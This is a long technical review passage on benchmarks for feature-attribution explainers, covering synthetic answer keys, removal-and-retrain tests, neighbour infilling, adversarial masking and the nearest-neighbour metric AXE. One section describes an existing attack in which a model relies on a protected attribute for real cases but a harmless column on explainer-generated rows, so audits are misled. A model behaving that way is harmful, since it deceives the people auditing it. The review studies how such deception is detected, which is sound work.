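For a key of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and an explanation of (0.5, 0.5, 0), SIM is 0.5 + 0.2 + 0 = 0.7. A perfect match gives 1. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) is roughly Σ gⱼ log(gⱼ/eⱼ). Lower is better, and KL becomes large when an explainer assigns almost no weight to an important feature. Images and series also have an AUC score, a variant of AUC-ROC that compares relevant positions with randomly chosen ones. Random scores again get about 0.5.

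Two of the explainers, T-SHAP and LORE, are new here. T-SHAP, from *TSHAP* (Le Nguyen and Ifrim, 2025), slides a window along the series and treats the window as one feature and everything outside it as another. With only two features, computing an exact Shapley value takes four model outputs. A second version (ROI) merges neighbouring high-scoring windows into regions. LORE fits a decision tree to artificial rows near the input, and the study scores each feature by how well the tree's splits on it separate the classes.

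| Explainer | Silhouettes: SIM / AUC / KL | Series: SIM / AUC / KL | Table: SIM / KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.378 / 0.500 / 1.903 | – | 0.980 / 0.092 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 / 0.555 / 1.895 | – | 0.636 / 2.011 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.380 / 0.510 / 1.905 | – | 0.642 / 1.983 |
| LIME | 0.293 / 0.932 / 1.217 | 0.442 / 0.646 / 0.907 | 0.560 / 3.806 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 / 0.848 / 1.551 | 0.007 / 0.500 / 5.315 | 0.601 / 2.315 |
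| RISE | 0.343 / 0.573 / 1.915 | 0.522 / 0.709 / 0.790 | – |
| T-SHAP (window) | – | 0.424 / 0.490 / 1.055 | – |
| T-SHAP (ROI) | – | 0.386 / 0.490 / 1.784 | – |
| LORE | – | – | 0.784 / 1.204 |

On silhouettes, LIME has the worst SIM but the best AUC and KL. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues attribute its AUC to superpixels that follow the edge of the bird, so the background gets little or no score. A copy of the silhouette, made without using the network, would also give the background a score of zero, but the study doesn't include this control.

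The averages for silhouettes also hide a split. Integrated Gradients has a mean SIM of 0.380 with a standard deviation of 0.430. On a scale from 0 to 1, this is possible only if at least two-thirds of the images scored below 0.2 or above 0.8, so the mean describes few of them. (KernelSHAP's printed standard deviation of 1.210 is impossible on this scale. It is identical to the one for its KL, so it is probably a copying error.)

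The AUC of 0.510 for Integrated Gradients is also odd. With an all-zero baseline, the method gives every black pixel a score of exactly zero, so the size of the scores should easily separate the bird from the background. Negative scores, rescaled inputs or a network whose output has levelled off could each explain the result, but only the last would be a property of the network.

### An answer key that is almost a derivative

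Gradient's 0.980 on the table looks like the clearest success in the study, but the answer key makes it almost inevitable. For a small step h,

f(x) − f(x with xⱼ lowered by h) ≈ h × ∂f/∂xⱼ.

With h = 1/100, the key is the gradient divided by 100, and this factor cancels when SIM scales the scores to sum to 1. This holds for any model whose output is reasonably smooth over a hundredth of a feature's range.

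This example uses the weighted sum in the label formula as the model and the row x = (0.9, 0.5, 0.1) as the input. The three terms are 0.494, 0.177 and 0.020, which add up to 0.690, so the label is 1. Lowering each feature separately by one level reduces the sum by 0.00129, 0.00280 and 0.00194, respectively. The corresponding slopes, divided by 100, are 0.00123, 0.00278 and 0.00194.

The next table scales everything to sum to 1 and shows how each explanation would score if the answer key came from setting a feature to zero.

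| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | SIM, one-level key | SIM, set-to-zero key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key: lower by 1/100 | 0.214 | 0.464 | 0.322 | | |
| Key: set to zero | 0.716 | 0.256 | 0.028 | | |
| Gradient | 0.207 | 0.467 | 0.326 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| Integrated Gradients or Shapley values, zero baseline | 0.716 | 0.256 | 0.028 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| The same score for every feature | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.87 | 0.62 |

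The two keys rank the features in opposite orders. x₁ supplies 72% of the sum, but the sine curve is nearly flat at 0.9, so a small change in x₁ has the least effect of the three. The first key suits a user who wants to know which feature would move the output if it changed slightly, and the second suits one who wants to know how much each feature contributes to the output. In this study, DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients, LIME and KernelSHAP all compared the input with zero, so they measured contributions but were scored against the key for small changes.

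The last row is a null explainer, and it beats Integrated Gradients under the one-level key. A constant explainer would also score well on other inputs, with an average SIM of about 0.73 against the formula's slopes over 27 evenly spaced rows, where each feature is 1/6, 1/2 or 5/6. The trained network's slopes may differ, but 0.73 is higher than the scores of DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients, LIME and KernelSHAP on the table, which range from 0.56 to 0.64. Those scores are therefore poor evidence that the four methods describe the network badly.

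The framework of Han and colleagues, in which explainers differ in the region they describe, predicts this result. Gradient's region shrinks towards the input, while KernelSHAP switches whole features on and off, so choosing a one-level step also determined which explainer won. Han and colleagues' "no free lunch" theorem concerns one input to one model, so finding different winners on birds and on tables doesn't test it, although Miró-Nicolau and colleagues say that their results support it.

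### Deleting a whole part

Removing a wing is a much larger change than lowering a number by 1/100, so the key for birds isn't a derivative. It has other problems, mainly that some parts can replace each other.

Suppose the network gives the right class a probability of 0.99 if the image shows the beak, the tail or both, and 0.02 if it shows neither. Removing only the beak or only the tail changes nothing, so both get a correct score of 0. If removing the feet lowers the probability from 0.99 to 0.98, the feet get all of the importance after SIM scales the key to sum to 1. An explainer that splits the credit between beak and tail, as Shapley values do for a logical OR, would score close to 0.

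This may be common in the bird data, since four of the five parts are usually enough to identify the class. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that single removals assume a simplified model that processes each part separately. Their completeness score partly makes up for this, because one of its tests accepts any set of parts sufficient to recognise the bird. The 2026 framework keeps only the single removals.

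A part's size also affects its share of the key. Suppose removing a 50-pixel beak lowers the output by 0.6 and removing a 1,000-pixel wing lowers it by 0.3. If every pixel gets its part's full score, as the description suggests, the beak's pixels add up to 30 and the wing's to 300. The wing then accounts for 91% of the key, although removing the beak lowers the output twice as much. An explainer that gave the beak a total of 0.6 and the wing 0.3, each spread evenly over its pixels, would have a SIM of only 0.42. Hesse and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing whole parts instead of pixels.

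The silhouettes and outlines also change what "removal" means. FunnyBirds renders the scene again without the eye, so the head is visible where the eye used to be. In a silhouette, setting the eye's pixels to 0 leaves a black hole in a white head. The outline series follows only the outer edge and doesn't include the hole, so an eye that lies inside the head always has a correct score of 0 in that series.

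Removing a part can also shift the rest of the series. Suppose the wing takes up steps 300 to 499, and without it the edge of the body needs only 60 steps. A tail that began at step 700 now begins at step 560. Keeping the original centre preserves only the distances, although Miró-Nicolau and colleagues write that it ensures that each step still refers to the same place on the bird. The key therefore measures the combined effect of losing the wing and shifting everything after it. RISE and T-SHAP replace values in place, so they measure the effect of a different change.

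### KernelSHAP's settings

KernelSHAP's results depend heavily on how the study set it up. On silhouettes, it could test only 25 combinations of superpixels, while LIME could test 1,500. KernelSHAP estimates one score per superpixel, so an image with more than 25 superpixels gives it more unknowns than measurements. Testing 25 combinations is usually enough for the table, because three features have only eight on-off combinations. Its SIM of 0.601 on the table has more to do with the answer key than with the number of combinations tested.

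For time series, each time step was a separate feature. Replacing one of a thousand points on an outline hardly changes its shape, and Le Nguyen and Ifrim warn that treating steps separately ignores their order and requires too much computation at around 100 steps. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the SIM of 0.007 and describe the scores as almost uncorrelated with the key. But unrelated scores would normally have a much higher SIM. Random scores would have a SIM of about 0.2 if the key were spread evenly over a fifth of the steps.

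A SIM of 0.007 suggests instead that almost every step got a score of zero. Since version 0.47.0, the SHAP library has kept only ten features in each KernelSHAP explanation by default, according to its documentation. If the key were spread evenly over 1,251 steps, ten steps could overlap with at most 10/1,251 = 0.008 of it. The AUC of 0.500, with a standard deviation of only 0.003, is also consistent with this, because nearly all steps would be tied at zero. The study doesn't specify this setting, so this cause is likely but unconfirmed.

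KernelSHAP and T-SHAP also both used a weak reference series. They filled in missing steps from the "balanced centroid", the average of the class averages, which saves computing time. In Le Nguyen and Ifrim's own test, T-SHAP's cosine similarity to the known answer was 0.646 with the balanced centroid and 0.906 when it filled in the steps from the training data.

### When scores from different data types are comparable

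The best SIM was 0.380 on silhouettes, 0.522 on series and 0.980 on the table. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues think explainers generally did better on the table because it is less complex. That may be part of the reason, but almost everything else changed too, and four conditions would have to hold before anyone could compare scores across the three data types.

- **The same question.** The best table score comes from a key that asks about tiny changes, while the other two ask about whole parts. Without Gradient, the highest SIM on the table is LORE's 0.784.
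- **The same explainers and settings.** Only LIME and KernelSHAP appear in all three columns. RISE appears in two, but it kept each cell of its mask with a probability of 0.1 on silhouettes and 0.5 on series. The study concludes that perturbation methods, which hide or alter parts of the input, are particularly well suited to series, yet it tested no gradient-based method there.
- **The same chance level.** A constant explainer would get about 0.73 on the table. If a bird filled a tenth of the picture, the same explainer would get at most 0.1 on silhouettes. On series, it would get 0.5 if the key were spread evenly over half of the outline, close to RISE's 0.522, although RISE's AUC of 0.709 indicates that it did find relevant steps. Rescaling SIM so that a null explainer gets 0 would help, as Baer and colleagues did with their precision-recall metric.
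- **Comparable models.** A network that tells apart 47 kinds of bird and one that separates two classes with a smooth formula may differ in how easy they are to explain, whatever form the data take.

The bird data could meet most of these conditions because the silhouettes and outlines show the same animals. A matching table would have one column per part, giving its shape or the value "missing". Removing the beak would then mean the same thing in all three formats, and an explainer's scores could be summed for each part before comparison. In 2020, Ismail and colleagues came closer to a controlled comparison by giving the same grid of numbers to an image network and a time-series network, which kept the data and the answer key fixed.

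### How much of the framework is new

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody had proposed a synthetic ground truth for time series before. This is hard to reconcile with the definition in *Exploring SAIG Methods for an Objective Evaluation of XAI* (Miró-Nicolau, Moyà-Alcover and Arias-Duart, 2026), a review with the same first author. That definition includes any synthetic dataset or procedure that comes with a correct or partly correct explanation. Datasets with planted windows meet it, and Ismail and colleagues had published 70 of them six years earlier.

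Le Nguyen and Ifrim had already produced a model-level key for time series in 2025, in the paper that introduced T-SHAP. This weakens the possible defence that the new key describes the model, while planted windows are data-level ground truth. Le Nguyen and Ifrim's hand-written model solves a version of the two-frequency task from Turbé and colleagues by counting the cycles in each burst. The correct score for each step in a burst is the burst's frequency minus 30, which is half the threshold of 60, so steps in bursts with frequencies of 20 and 50 score −10 and 20.

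The new element seems to be an answer key measured on a trained time-series classifier by removing part of the object that the series represents. Earlier benchmark designers had to choose between using a trained model without knowing what its predictions depended on and using a hand-written model that nobody would use in practice.

The study also claims the first faithful local answer key for tables, meaning one that applies to a single row, but the case for this is weaker. Guidotti, one of its three authors, had already built classifiers with a known reason for every decision. The study objects that such rule-based classifiers suit only explainers that work from inputs and outputs, but the hand-built networks in XAI-Units also have gradients. The study also groups XAI-Bench with methods that define importance for the whole dataset, although XAI-Bench calculates Shapley values row by row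 from the trained model.

The one-level drop can be calculated without synthetic data for any model with numerical inputs. With three features, this takes four runs of the model, so someone who wants this quantity can calculate it directly instead of looking for the explainer that best approximates it.

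## Removing features from real data

Real photographs, heart recordings and loan applications don't come with masks or formulas that identify the important features, so researchers who evaluate explainers on them usually run a removal test. They delete or replace features in order of their scores and record how the model's output changes. Each removed value needs a replacement, and most of the test's problems come from that replacement.

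### From a ranking to a curve

Suppose a credit model adds up four columns. An applicant has 4 points for income, 3 for savings, 2 for years in her job and 1 for the age of her account, so her score is 10. The average applicant has 3.5, 0.5, 1 and 1 in the same columns. One explainer ranks the columns by her points: income, savings, job, account (ranking A). Another ranks them by how far her points exceed the average applicant's: savings, job, income, account (ranking B).

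1. Replace the highest-ranked feature, run the model and note the output.
2. Replace the next feature as well, and continue until none is left.
3. Plot the output against the share of features removed.
4. Calculate the area under the curve. A smaller area is better, because the output fell sooner.

| Number of features removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking A, highest first, replaced by zero | 10 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3.75 |
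| Ranking B, highest first, replaced by zero | 10 | 7 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 4.50 |
| Ranking A, lowest first, replaced by zero | 10 | 9 | 7 | 4 | 0 | 6.25 |
| Ranking A, highest first, replaced by the average | 10 | 9.5 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 7.63 |
| Ranking B, highest first, replaced by the average | 10 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 6 | 6 | 7.00 |

Removing the highest-ranked features first gives the deletion curve. An insertion curve starts with every feature replaced and restores the highest-ranked first, so a larger area under the curve is better. If the replacement values are the same, removing the lowest-ranked features first produces the same inputs in reverse order and gives the same area.

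Ranking A wins when removed features are replaced with zeros, and ranking B wins when they are replaced with averages. Neither explainer has made a mistake, since one measured contributions against zero and the other against the average applicant. The replacement value therefore determines which baseline an explainer has to use to score well.

The curves also depend only on the order of the scores. An explainer that returned (100, 3, 2, 1) would get the same areas as one that returned (4, 3, 2, 1).

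### Pixels, time steps and columns

A pixel can be removed by setting it to black, replacing it with the dataset's average colour or filling it in from its neighbours. Black can also be part of the original image, as in a photo of a black cat, so it doesn't always look like missing information.

A time step set to zero may mean silence in a sound recording or a stopped heart in pulse readings. A single missing value can be estimated closely from the neighbouring steps, so tests on time series often remove whole intervals, and some remove a band of frequencies instead.

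In *BEExAI*, Sithakoul, Meftah and Feutry (2024) list several replacements for values removed from a table column: zero, the mean, the median, a randomly sampled value, and values from a row with the opposite label or from the most distant row. They use zero in their benchmark of about 50 datasets, because a neural network's output then tends to be close to zero. They note that nobody has properly measured how much this choice affects the results.

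Replacing a feature with zero has different effects in different columns. In a standardised column, zero is the average. In a column that codes men as 0 and women as 1, the replacement leaves men's data unchanged and recodes women as men. Replacing a value with the column's average can also create impossible combinations. If the average age is 38, a 60-year-old with 40 years of work experience becomes a 38-year-old with 40 years of work experience.

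### Damage from unfamiliar inputs

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how much of the drop comes from such unfamiliar inputs. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 network fell from 76.68% on intact photographs to 0.5% on the damaged ones. New networks trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%, which shows that most of the information needed was still there but the original network couldn't use it.

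The pattern of removed pixels can affect a comparison of explainers because the network may react to the pattern itself. One explainer's top pixels may be scattered, while another's may form a patch.

Hooker and colleagues also built a small test in which the right answer is known. Each row has 16 features that contain the same strong noise, and four of them also contain a weak signal that determines the label. They ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the twelve signal-free features at the top. When they removed features in that order without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. When they trained a new model after each removal, accuracy held until 75% of the features were gone and they began removing the informative ones.

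They count the first result as a failure of the test, but whether it is one depends on the question being asked. A linear model can use the twelve signal-free features to subtract noise from the other four, which makes the twelve suppressors, like the background pixel in the image example. The original model does depend on them, although retraining shows that a different model could work without them.

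### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". It computes an explanation for every image in the training and test sets, replaces the 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels ranked most important with the average colour, and trains a new network from scratch on the altered images. A larger drop in the new network's accuracy indicates a better explainer.

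They applied it to ImageNet and to collections of food and bird photographs. Including a variant that keeps the top-ranked pixels instead of removing them, they made 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each, for a total of 2,700. Their controls were random scores and the Sobel edge filter.

The gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop (a gradient variant that blocks negative signals as they pass back through the network) did worse than random scores on all three datasets and were no better than the edge filter. SmoothGrad didn't help. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than random scores. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance.

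This result would be alarming if ROAR measured faithfulness, but there are at least three other reasons why an explainer might score badly.

**The new network can use other features.** In the tabular example with two income columns, x₂ is a slightly inaccurate copy of x₁, the label is x₁ and the model is f = x₂. A faithful explainer ranks x₂ first. ROAR deletes x₂ and trains a new model, which uses x₁ instead and reduces the squared error from 0.01 to 0, so the faithful explanation looks worthless. After ROAR deletes two columns, an explainer that ranks both incomes at the top looks excellent, although the original model never used x₁.

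ROAR therefore measures how much information about the label only the removed features held. *GANMEX* (2020) similarly describes removal without retraining as a measure of the particular model, and ROAR as more of an indicator of the key features in the dataset. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the network they evaluate is not the one being explained. They argue that a drop in accuracy still makes it very likely that the removed features were informative to the original model, and that redundant features would show up as a sudden drop once the last of them is removed. This is a reasonable defence of good scores, but it leaves the meaning of bad scores ambiguous.

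**The shape or position of the removed region can reveal the class.** Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A perfect explainer marks the object, ROAR paints it grey, and a new network trained on the altered images predicts the class from the position of the grey patch. Accuracy stays at 100%, so the perfect explainer gets the worst possible score.

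Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found this effect in real data. They trained a network to classify images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Its input was only the masks that show which pixels an explainer would remove, without any pixel values. For one explainer, accuracy reached almost 80%, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

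They split the information about the class C in an altered image x′ into parts, where M is the mask and I stands for mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another:

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′).

ROAR measures the left side. It should measure the first term on the right, which is the information in the pixel values once the mask is known. The second term is the information in the mask. The third is the information the mask adds once the altered image is known. With a single fill colour, anyone can read the mask off the image, so the third term is zero and the left side includes all the information in the mask.

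Cai, Ardoin and colleagues point out in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (2026) that removing the highest-scoring features first leaves the most negative ones in place, even though these can also help identify the class. Even part of the correct object can have a negative score. Suppose a network gives "kite", "hawk" and "eagle" equal scores, and a curved beak then adds 1 to "kite" and 2 to each of the others. The beak is evidence for a kite, but after softmax the probability of "kite" falls from 0.33 to 0.16. An accurate explainer therefore gives the beak a negative score, so the beak stays in the image and helps the new network.

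This fits a result from Hooker and colleagues. When they squared the scores of the three basic explainers, so that large negative scores moved to the top of the ranking, all three went from below the random control to slightly above it.

It may not explain why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did so much better than that. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two seemed to remove whole objects, which are harder to guess from their surroundings than the scattered pixels the other explainers removed. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias towards blurry attributions, and blurring a heatmap adds no information about the model.

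### Keeping the top features instead

Cai and colleagues suggest keeping the top features and removing the rest. This tests whether the features the explainer chose are enough for a prediction, so the explainer isn't penalized for leaving out a duplicate of one of them. To save time and stay closer to the original model, they fine-tune only the network's last layer. They use 10% of the training images and 10% of the usual training time, which makes this about 100 times faster than retraining on the kept features.

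They compared the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients on three small image collections. As in the earlier study, all three explainers did worse than random under ROAR with 90% of the pixels removed. Under the new scheme, Integrated Gradients did best every time. The next table gives the area between the accuracy curves for removing the least relevant pixels first and removing the most relevant first, so larger is better.

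| Dataset | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 26.01 | 39.48 | 72.48 |
| CIFAR-10 | −1.44 | 5.24 | 20.03 |
| STL10 (larger photographs) | −0.41 | 0.92 | 21.67 |

Cai and colleagues treat this as support for their scheme, because theory led them to expect Integrated Gradients to do best. That argument is partly circular, since by their own account the baseline in Integrated Gradients also defines the replacement value in the test. The explainer and the test therefore compare features against the same value, as with zeros and ranking A, while the other two explainers have no baseline.

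Under this scheme, Integrated Gradients scored 21.50 on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 but only 3.31 with a transformer, where its curves were almost the same as those for random scores. Hooker and colleagues had also tried keeping the top pixels and fully retraining the model, but found that this hardly separated the explainers.

### Filling holes from their neighbours

Rong and colleagues tried to make the removed pixels harder to detect instead. Their method, ROAD ("remove and debias"), replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours. The four direct neighbours have a weight of 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones 1/12 each. If the direct neighbours are all 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the new value is 4/6 × 0.6 + 4/12 × 0.3 = 0.5. Where neighbours are missing too, the method solves the averaging equations for all missing pixels together. It then adds a little random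 noise so that a network can't learn to recognise the averages.

To test it, they ranked eight explainers by removing the highest-scoring pixels first, then ranked them again by removing the lowest-scoring pixels first. With a single fill colour and retraining, the rank correlation between the two rankings was −0.01. One version of Integrated Gradients came last among four related methods in one order and first in the other. With the neighbour averages, the correlation rose to 0.61.

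Retraining also became nearly unnecessary. Rankings with and without it had a correlation of 0.84 when the highest-scoring features were removed first and 0.94 when the lowest-scoring were, compared with 0.15 and 0.09 when a single colour replaced the removed features. Without retraining, evaluating one explainer took 33 seconds instead of 3,903.

The saving is real, but two versions of a test can agree and both be wrong. If the removed region is plain sky, filling it in from neighbouring pixels restores it almost perfectly, so the test removes almost nothing. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* finds that ROAD, like ROAR, favours blurry attributions. ROAD also relies on neighbouring pixels being similar (direct neighbours in CIFAR-10 have a correlation of 0.89), and *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) notes that this limits it to images. A time series at least has neighbouring steps,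 but adjacent columns in a table, such as "income" and "postcode", need not hold similar values.

### Fine-tuning on random gaps

Researchers can also train a model in advance to handle missing features. Hesse and colleagues trained their bird networks on birds with missing parts, and Turbé and colleagues corrupted random parts of their training series. *F-Fidelity* (2024) generalizes this approach by fine-tuning the model on inputs with random parts masked. The masks don't come from an explainer, so the model can't infer the class from their shape, and one fine-tuned model can be used to test every explainer, whereas ROAR needs new networks for each.

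The validation is a meta-evaluation, a test of the metric itself. It starts with one explainer and adds increasing amounts of random noise to its scores, which produces a series of explainers whose correct order is known, from least to most noisy. A good metric should recover that order. *F-Fidelity* reports that its metric did so more reliably than existing ones on images, time series and text.

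A metric should at least recover that order. However, in practice people compare different kinds of explainers, such as Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients, and a metric could detect added noise perfectly while still favouring compact heatmaps over scattered ones. Fine-tuning also changes the model, so it is no longer quite the one that someone wanted explained.

### Testing the replacement itself

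Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM*, evaluate the replacement method as well as the explainers. Their check uses random scores, which carry no information, so removing the "highest" features first should lower accuracy as much as removing the "lowest" first. The area between the two accuracy curves should therefore be zero, and any other value comes from the test itself.

They compared replacing features with zeros, an extended version of ROAD, and a new method called AIM. For sounds and for EEGs, which record the brain's electrical activity, the extended ROAD fills a missing interval with a random path that passes through the original values at the interval's start, middle and end. AIM makes an adversarial copy of the input by changing every value slightly in the direction that increases the model's error, until the model's accuracy on full copies is close to chance. To remove a feature,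 AIM replaces its value with the one from the copy.

The areas below for random scores are averages over several datasets and models. The last columns show the most faithful explainer according to each method, where "absolute" means ignoring the signs of the scores.

| Data | Random scores: AIM / ROAD / zeros | Best under AIM | Best under ROAD | Best under zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 0.000 / 0.022 / −0.001 | SmoothGrad-CAM++ | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM |
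| Sound waves | 0.003 / 0.006 / 0.003 | Absolute gradient | Absolute Integrated Gradients | Absolute Integrated Gradients |
| Sound spectrograms | 0.001 / 0.088 / 0.002 | Absolute SmoothGrad | Gradient | SmoothGrad |
| EEG channels | 0.001 / 0.005 / 0.046 | SmoothGrad-Squared | Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients |
| EEG time windows | 0.003 / 0.006 / 0.126 | SmoothGrad-Squared | Absolute gradient × input | Integrated Gradients |
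| EEG frequencies | 0.003 / 0.002 / 0.069 | Gradient | SmoothGrad | SmoothGrad |

AIM is always fairly close to zero. Zeros pass the check on images and sound but fail on EEGs. Interpolation has its largest error on spectrograms, which show the strength of each frequency over time.

Some changes in which method ranks first are too small to mean much. On images, SmoothGrad-CAM++ leads Grad-CAM by 0.538 to 0.533 with AIM, and the standard deviations are about 0.1. The differences are much larger on spectrograms, where the plain gradient has an area of 0.657 with interpolation but 0.003 with AIM, about the same as random scores.

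The way AIM builds its copies probably explains that collapse. AIM moves each value in whichever direction increases the error, so for small changes the increase from one feature is roughly proportional to the absolute value of its gradient. Features with strongly positive and strongly negative gradients therefore do equal harm. A ranking by signed gradients puts one group at the top and the other at the bottom, so the two curves nearly coincide. In sound and EEG, four of AIM's five winners use absolute or squared gradients. AIM seems to implicitly treat a ranking by sensitivity to small changes as the correct one.

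Passing the random-score check doesn't rule this out, because the check only shows that AIM doesn't produce a difference where there is none. Hsieh and colleagues also compared the rankings from the two removal orders. AIM gave the most consistent rankings in 30 of 48 combinations of data, model and feature type, interpolation in 10 and zeros in 8. On ImageNet, interpolation was the most consistent for all three networks. They list tests on synthetic data with known relevant features as future work, which would be the natural way to find out whether the explanation methods AIM ranks highest are the best at identifying relevant features. AIM needs gradients, so it can't evaluate explanations of decision trees.

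### Time series and effects that differ by class

The EEG rows show how strongly the replacement affects results on time series. *A comprehensive analysis of perturbation methods...* (Šimić, Veas and Sabol, 2025) examines the same issue for neural networks that classify time series. Baer cites it as evidence that removal scores are sensitive to such implementation choices, and adds that the scores also differ systematically between classes.

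A class effect can arise when the replacement values resemble one of the classes. Suppose a network outputs "pulse" with probability 0.98 when a series contains a pulse, and "no pulse" with the same probability when it doesn't. If the explainer has located the pulse, replacing the steps it ranks highest with zeros soon destroys the pulse, and the curve for that class falls steeply. A flat line has no pulse, so the curve for the other class stays at 0.98 whichever steps are replaced. Every explainer therefore scores badly on that class, and the average over the dataset depends on the proportion of each class.

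Replacing values with zeros also favours one class in less obvious cases. If the classes are a small wave and a large wave, partly erasing the large wave makes it look small, while a partly erased small wave still looks small. Reporting the curves separately for each class would reveal the problem without extra computation, and trying several replacement values would show whether the zeros cause it.

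Baer and colleagues also compared removal scores with the overlap between the explanation and the planted window in their synthetic series. The two measures were only weakly correlated and often disagreed about which class had the better explanations. This doesn't show which measure was wrong, because removal scores test the model's behavior while the window describes the data. If a network responds only to the edges of a shifted stretch, a faithful explanation can score well on removal and badly on overlap. The disagreement does mean that a good removal score on real data can't replace the missing ground truth.

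### Nearest neighbours instead of removal

In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) reject both answer keys and removal tests. They want an evaluation to depend on the row being explained and on the model, but not on how the model behaves on inputs unlike the data.

Their argument against answer keys is about benchmarks such as OpenXAI, which use a linear model's coefficients as the key for every row. If the coefficients are (0.7, 0.3), any explanation that gives both features positive scores and x₁ the higher one gets full marks on the usual agreement measures. The same explanation would also get full marks if the coefficients were (0.99, 0.01) or (0.99, 0.98), although x₂ has very different effects in those two models. This is a fair criticism of coarse measures and fixed keys, but it doesn't apply to keys calculated for each row from the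 trained model, such as the Shapley values in XAI-Bench.

They object that each removal test is biased towards a particular explainer. Such a test alters copies of an input and checks how well an explainer's scores predict the model's outputs on them. An explainer that fits its scores to the same copies, using the same measure of error, must score best. Copies with random noise favour LIME, very small changes favour the gradient, and copies with whole features switched on and off favour SHAP. Han and colleagues had already reached much the same view of the explainers themselves.

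Their alternative, AXE, uses only real rows. For each row, it takes the n features that the explanation ranks highest, finds the k most similar rows on those features alone, and takes the most common model prediction among those rows. AXE rates the explanation as good if this matches the model's prediction for the original row. For one patient whom a network classified as diabetic, with n = 4 and k = 5, the share of neighbours that the network also classified as diabetic was 1.0 for SHAP's features, 0.8 for Integrated Gradients, 0.6 for LIME and 0.4 for the gradient.

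An example with two features shows how this differs from a removal test. The data form four clusters, centred at (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2), and the model predicts 1 if x₁ is positive. For the point (2, 2), the nearest rows on x₁ all have positive x₁, so the model predicts 1 for each of them and an explanation that ranks x₁ first scores about 1. The nearest rows on x₂ come from both upper clusters, so an explanation that ranks x₂ first scores about 0.5. In a test that adds noise, small changes to either feature leave the prediction the same. Noise in x₁ changes the prediction only when it is large enough to push the point past zero, into a region with little data.

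Rawal and colleagues then tried to detect deliberate deception. In an existing attack, a model uses a protected attribute, such as race or sex, to decide real cases, but uses a harmless column on the artificial rows that LIME or SHAP create, so the explanation names the harmless column. They built ten such models from three datasets on credit and crime. They made explanations by hand that named either the protected attribute or a harmless column as most important, and checked which kind each metric scored higher.

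AXE scored the honest explanations higher than the false ones for all ten models. A metric that adds noise to the top feature failed to do so for three models, and one that adds noise to the least important features failed for seven. For one of the credit models, the top-feature metric gave 0.032 to the honest explanation and 0.148 to the false one, while AXE gave them 1.000 and 0.680.

This is close to the easiest case for AXE, because a single column determines every decision and so predicts the model's output almost perfectly. The false explanations still scored between 0.68 and 0.77. When a model gives most rows the same answer, neighbours chosen on any column will often vote correctly, so scores should be compared with that of a null explainer. The method as published is also limited to tables and yes-or-no predictions. It assumes that the dataset is large enough for the neighbours to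 be similar, and that distances across columns with different units make sense.

Its largest assumption is that a predictive feature is an important one. Suppose a bank approves everyone whose recorded income x₂ is above average, and the table also contains x₁, a near copy of x₂. An explanation that names x₂ would score about 1.00. One that names x₁, which the model does not use, would still score about 0.97 if k is large, because the two columns fall on the same side of the average for 97% of applicants.

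Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, propose AXE for choosing between models that perform similarly but work differently. They write that it can determine when a model uses protected attributes, which holds when no other column predicts the decisions as well as the protected one. If two models make the same prediction for every row, but one uses sex and the other uses a perfect stand-in for it, AXE has to give any explanation the same score for both because it uses only their predictions. To tell the models apart, an auditor would have to change the sex in a row and leave the other columns as they are, which creates the kind of artificial row that AXE avoids.

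## Agreement with human judgement

Removal tests and AXE judge an explanation using the model's own outputs, while other benchmarks rely on people. People can mark the regions they consider important, and the benchmark compares the attribution with their marks. They can also rate explanations on a scale, or use them in a task such as predicting the model's output or correcting its mistakes. Marks and ratings mostly measure plausibility, while tasks measure whether an explanation is useful to people.

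### Marks on photographs

*Saliency-Bench* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) collects eight annotated image datasets. People marked the important regions in five of them, which include lung scans, X-rays of luggage and photographs of men and women. On the lung scans, up to four radiologists marked each nodule, and a mark counted if at least half of them agreed. For pets, actions and common objects, the benchmark uses the outline of the main object instead of a human explanation.

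The main metric is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that both the heatmap and the annotator mark, divided by the area that at least one of them marks. The benchmark also uses the pointing game and an insertion test. The table gives the results for a ResNet-18 network that classifies people in photographs as men or women. Higher scores are better in every column.

| Explainer | Average IoU | Pointing game | Insertion test |
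|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.344 | 0.214 | 0.363 |
| RISE | 0.342 | 0.331 | 0.845 |
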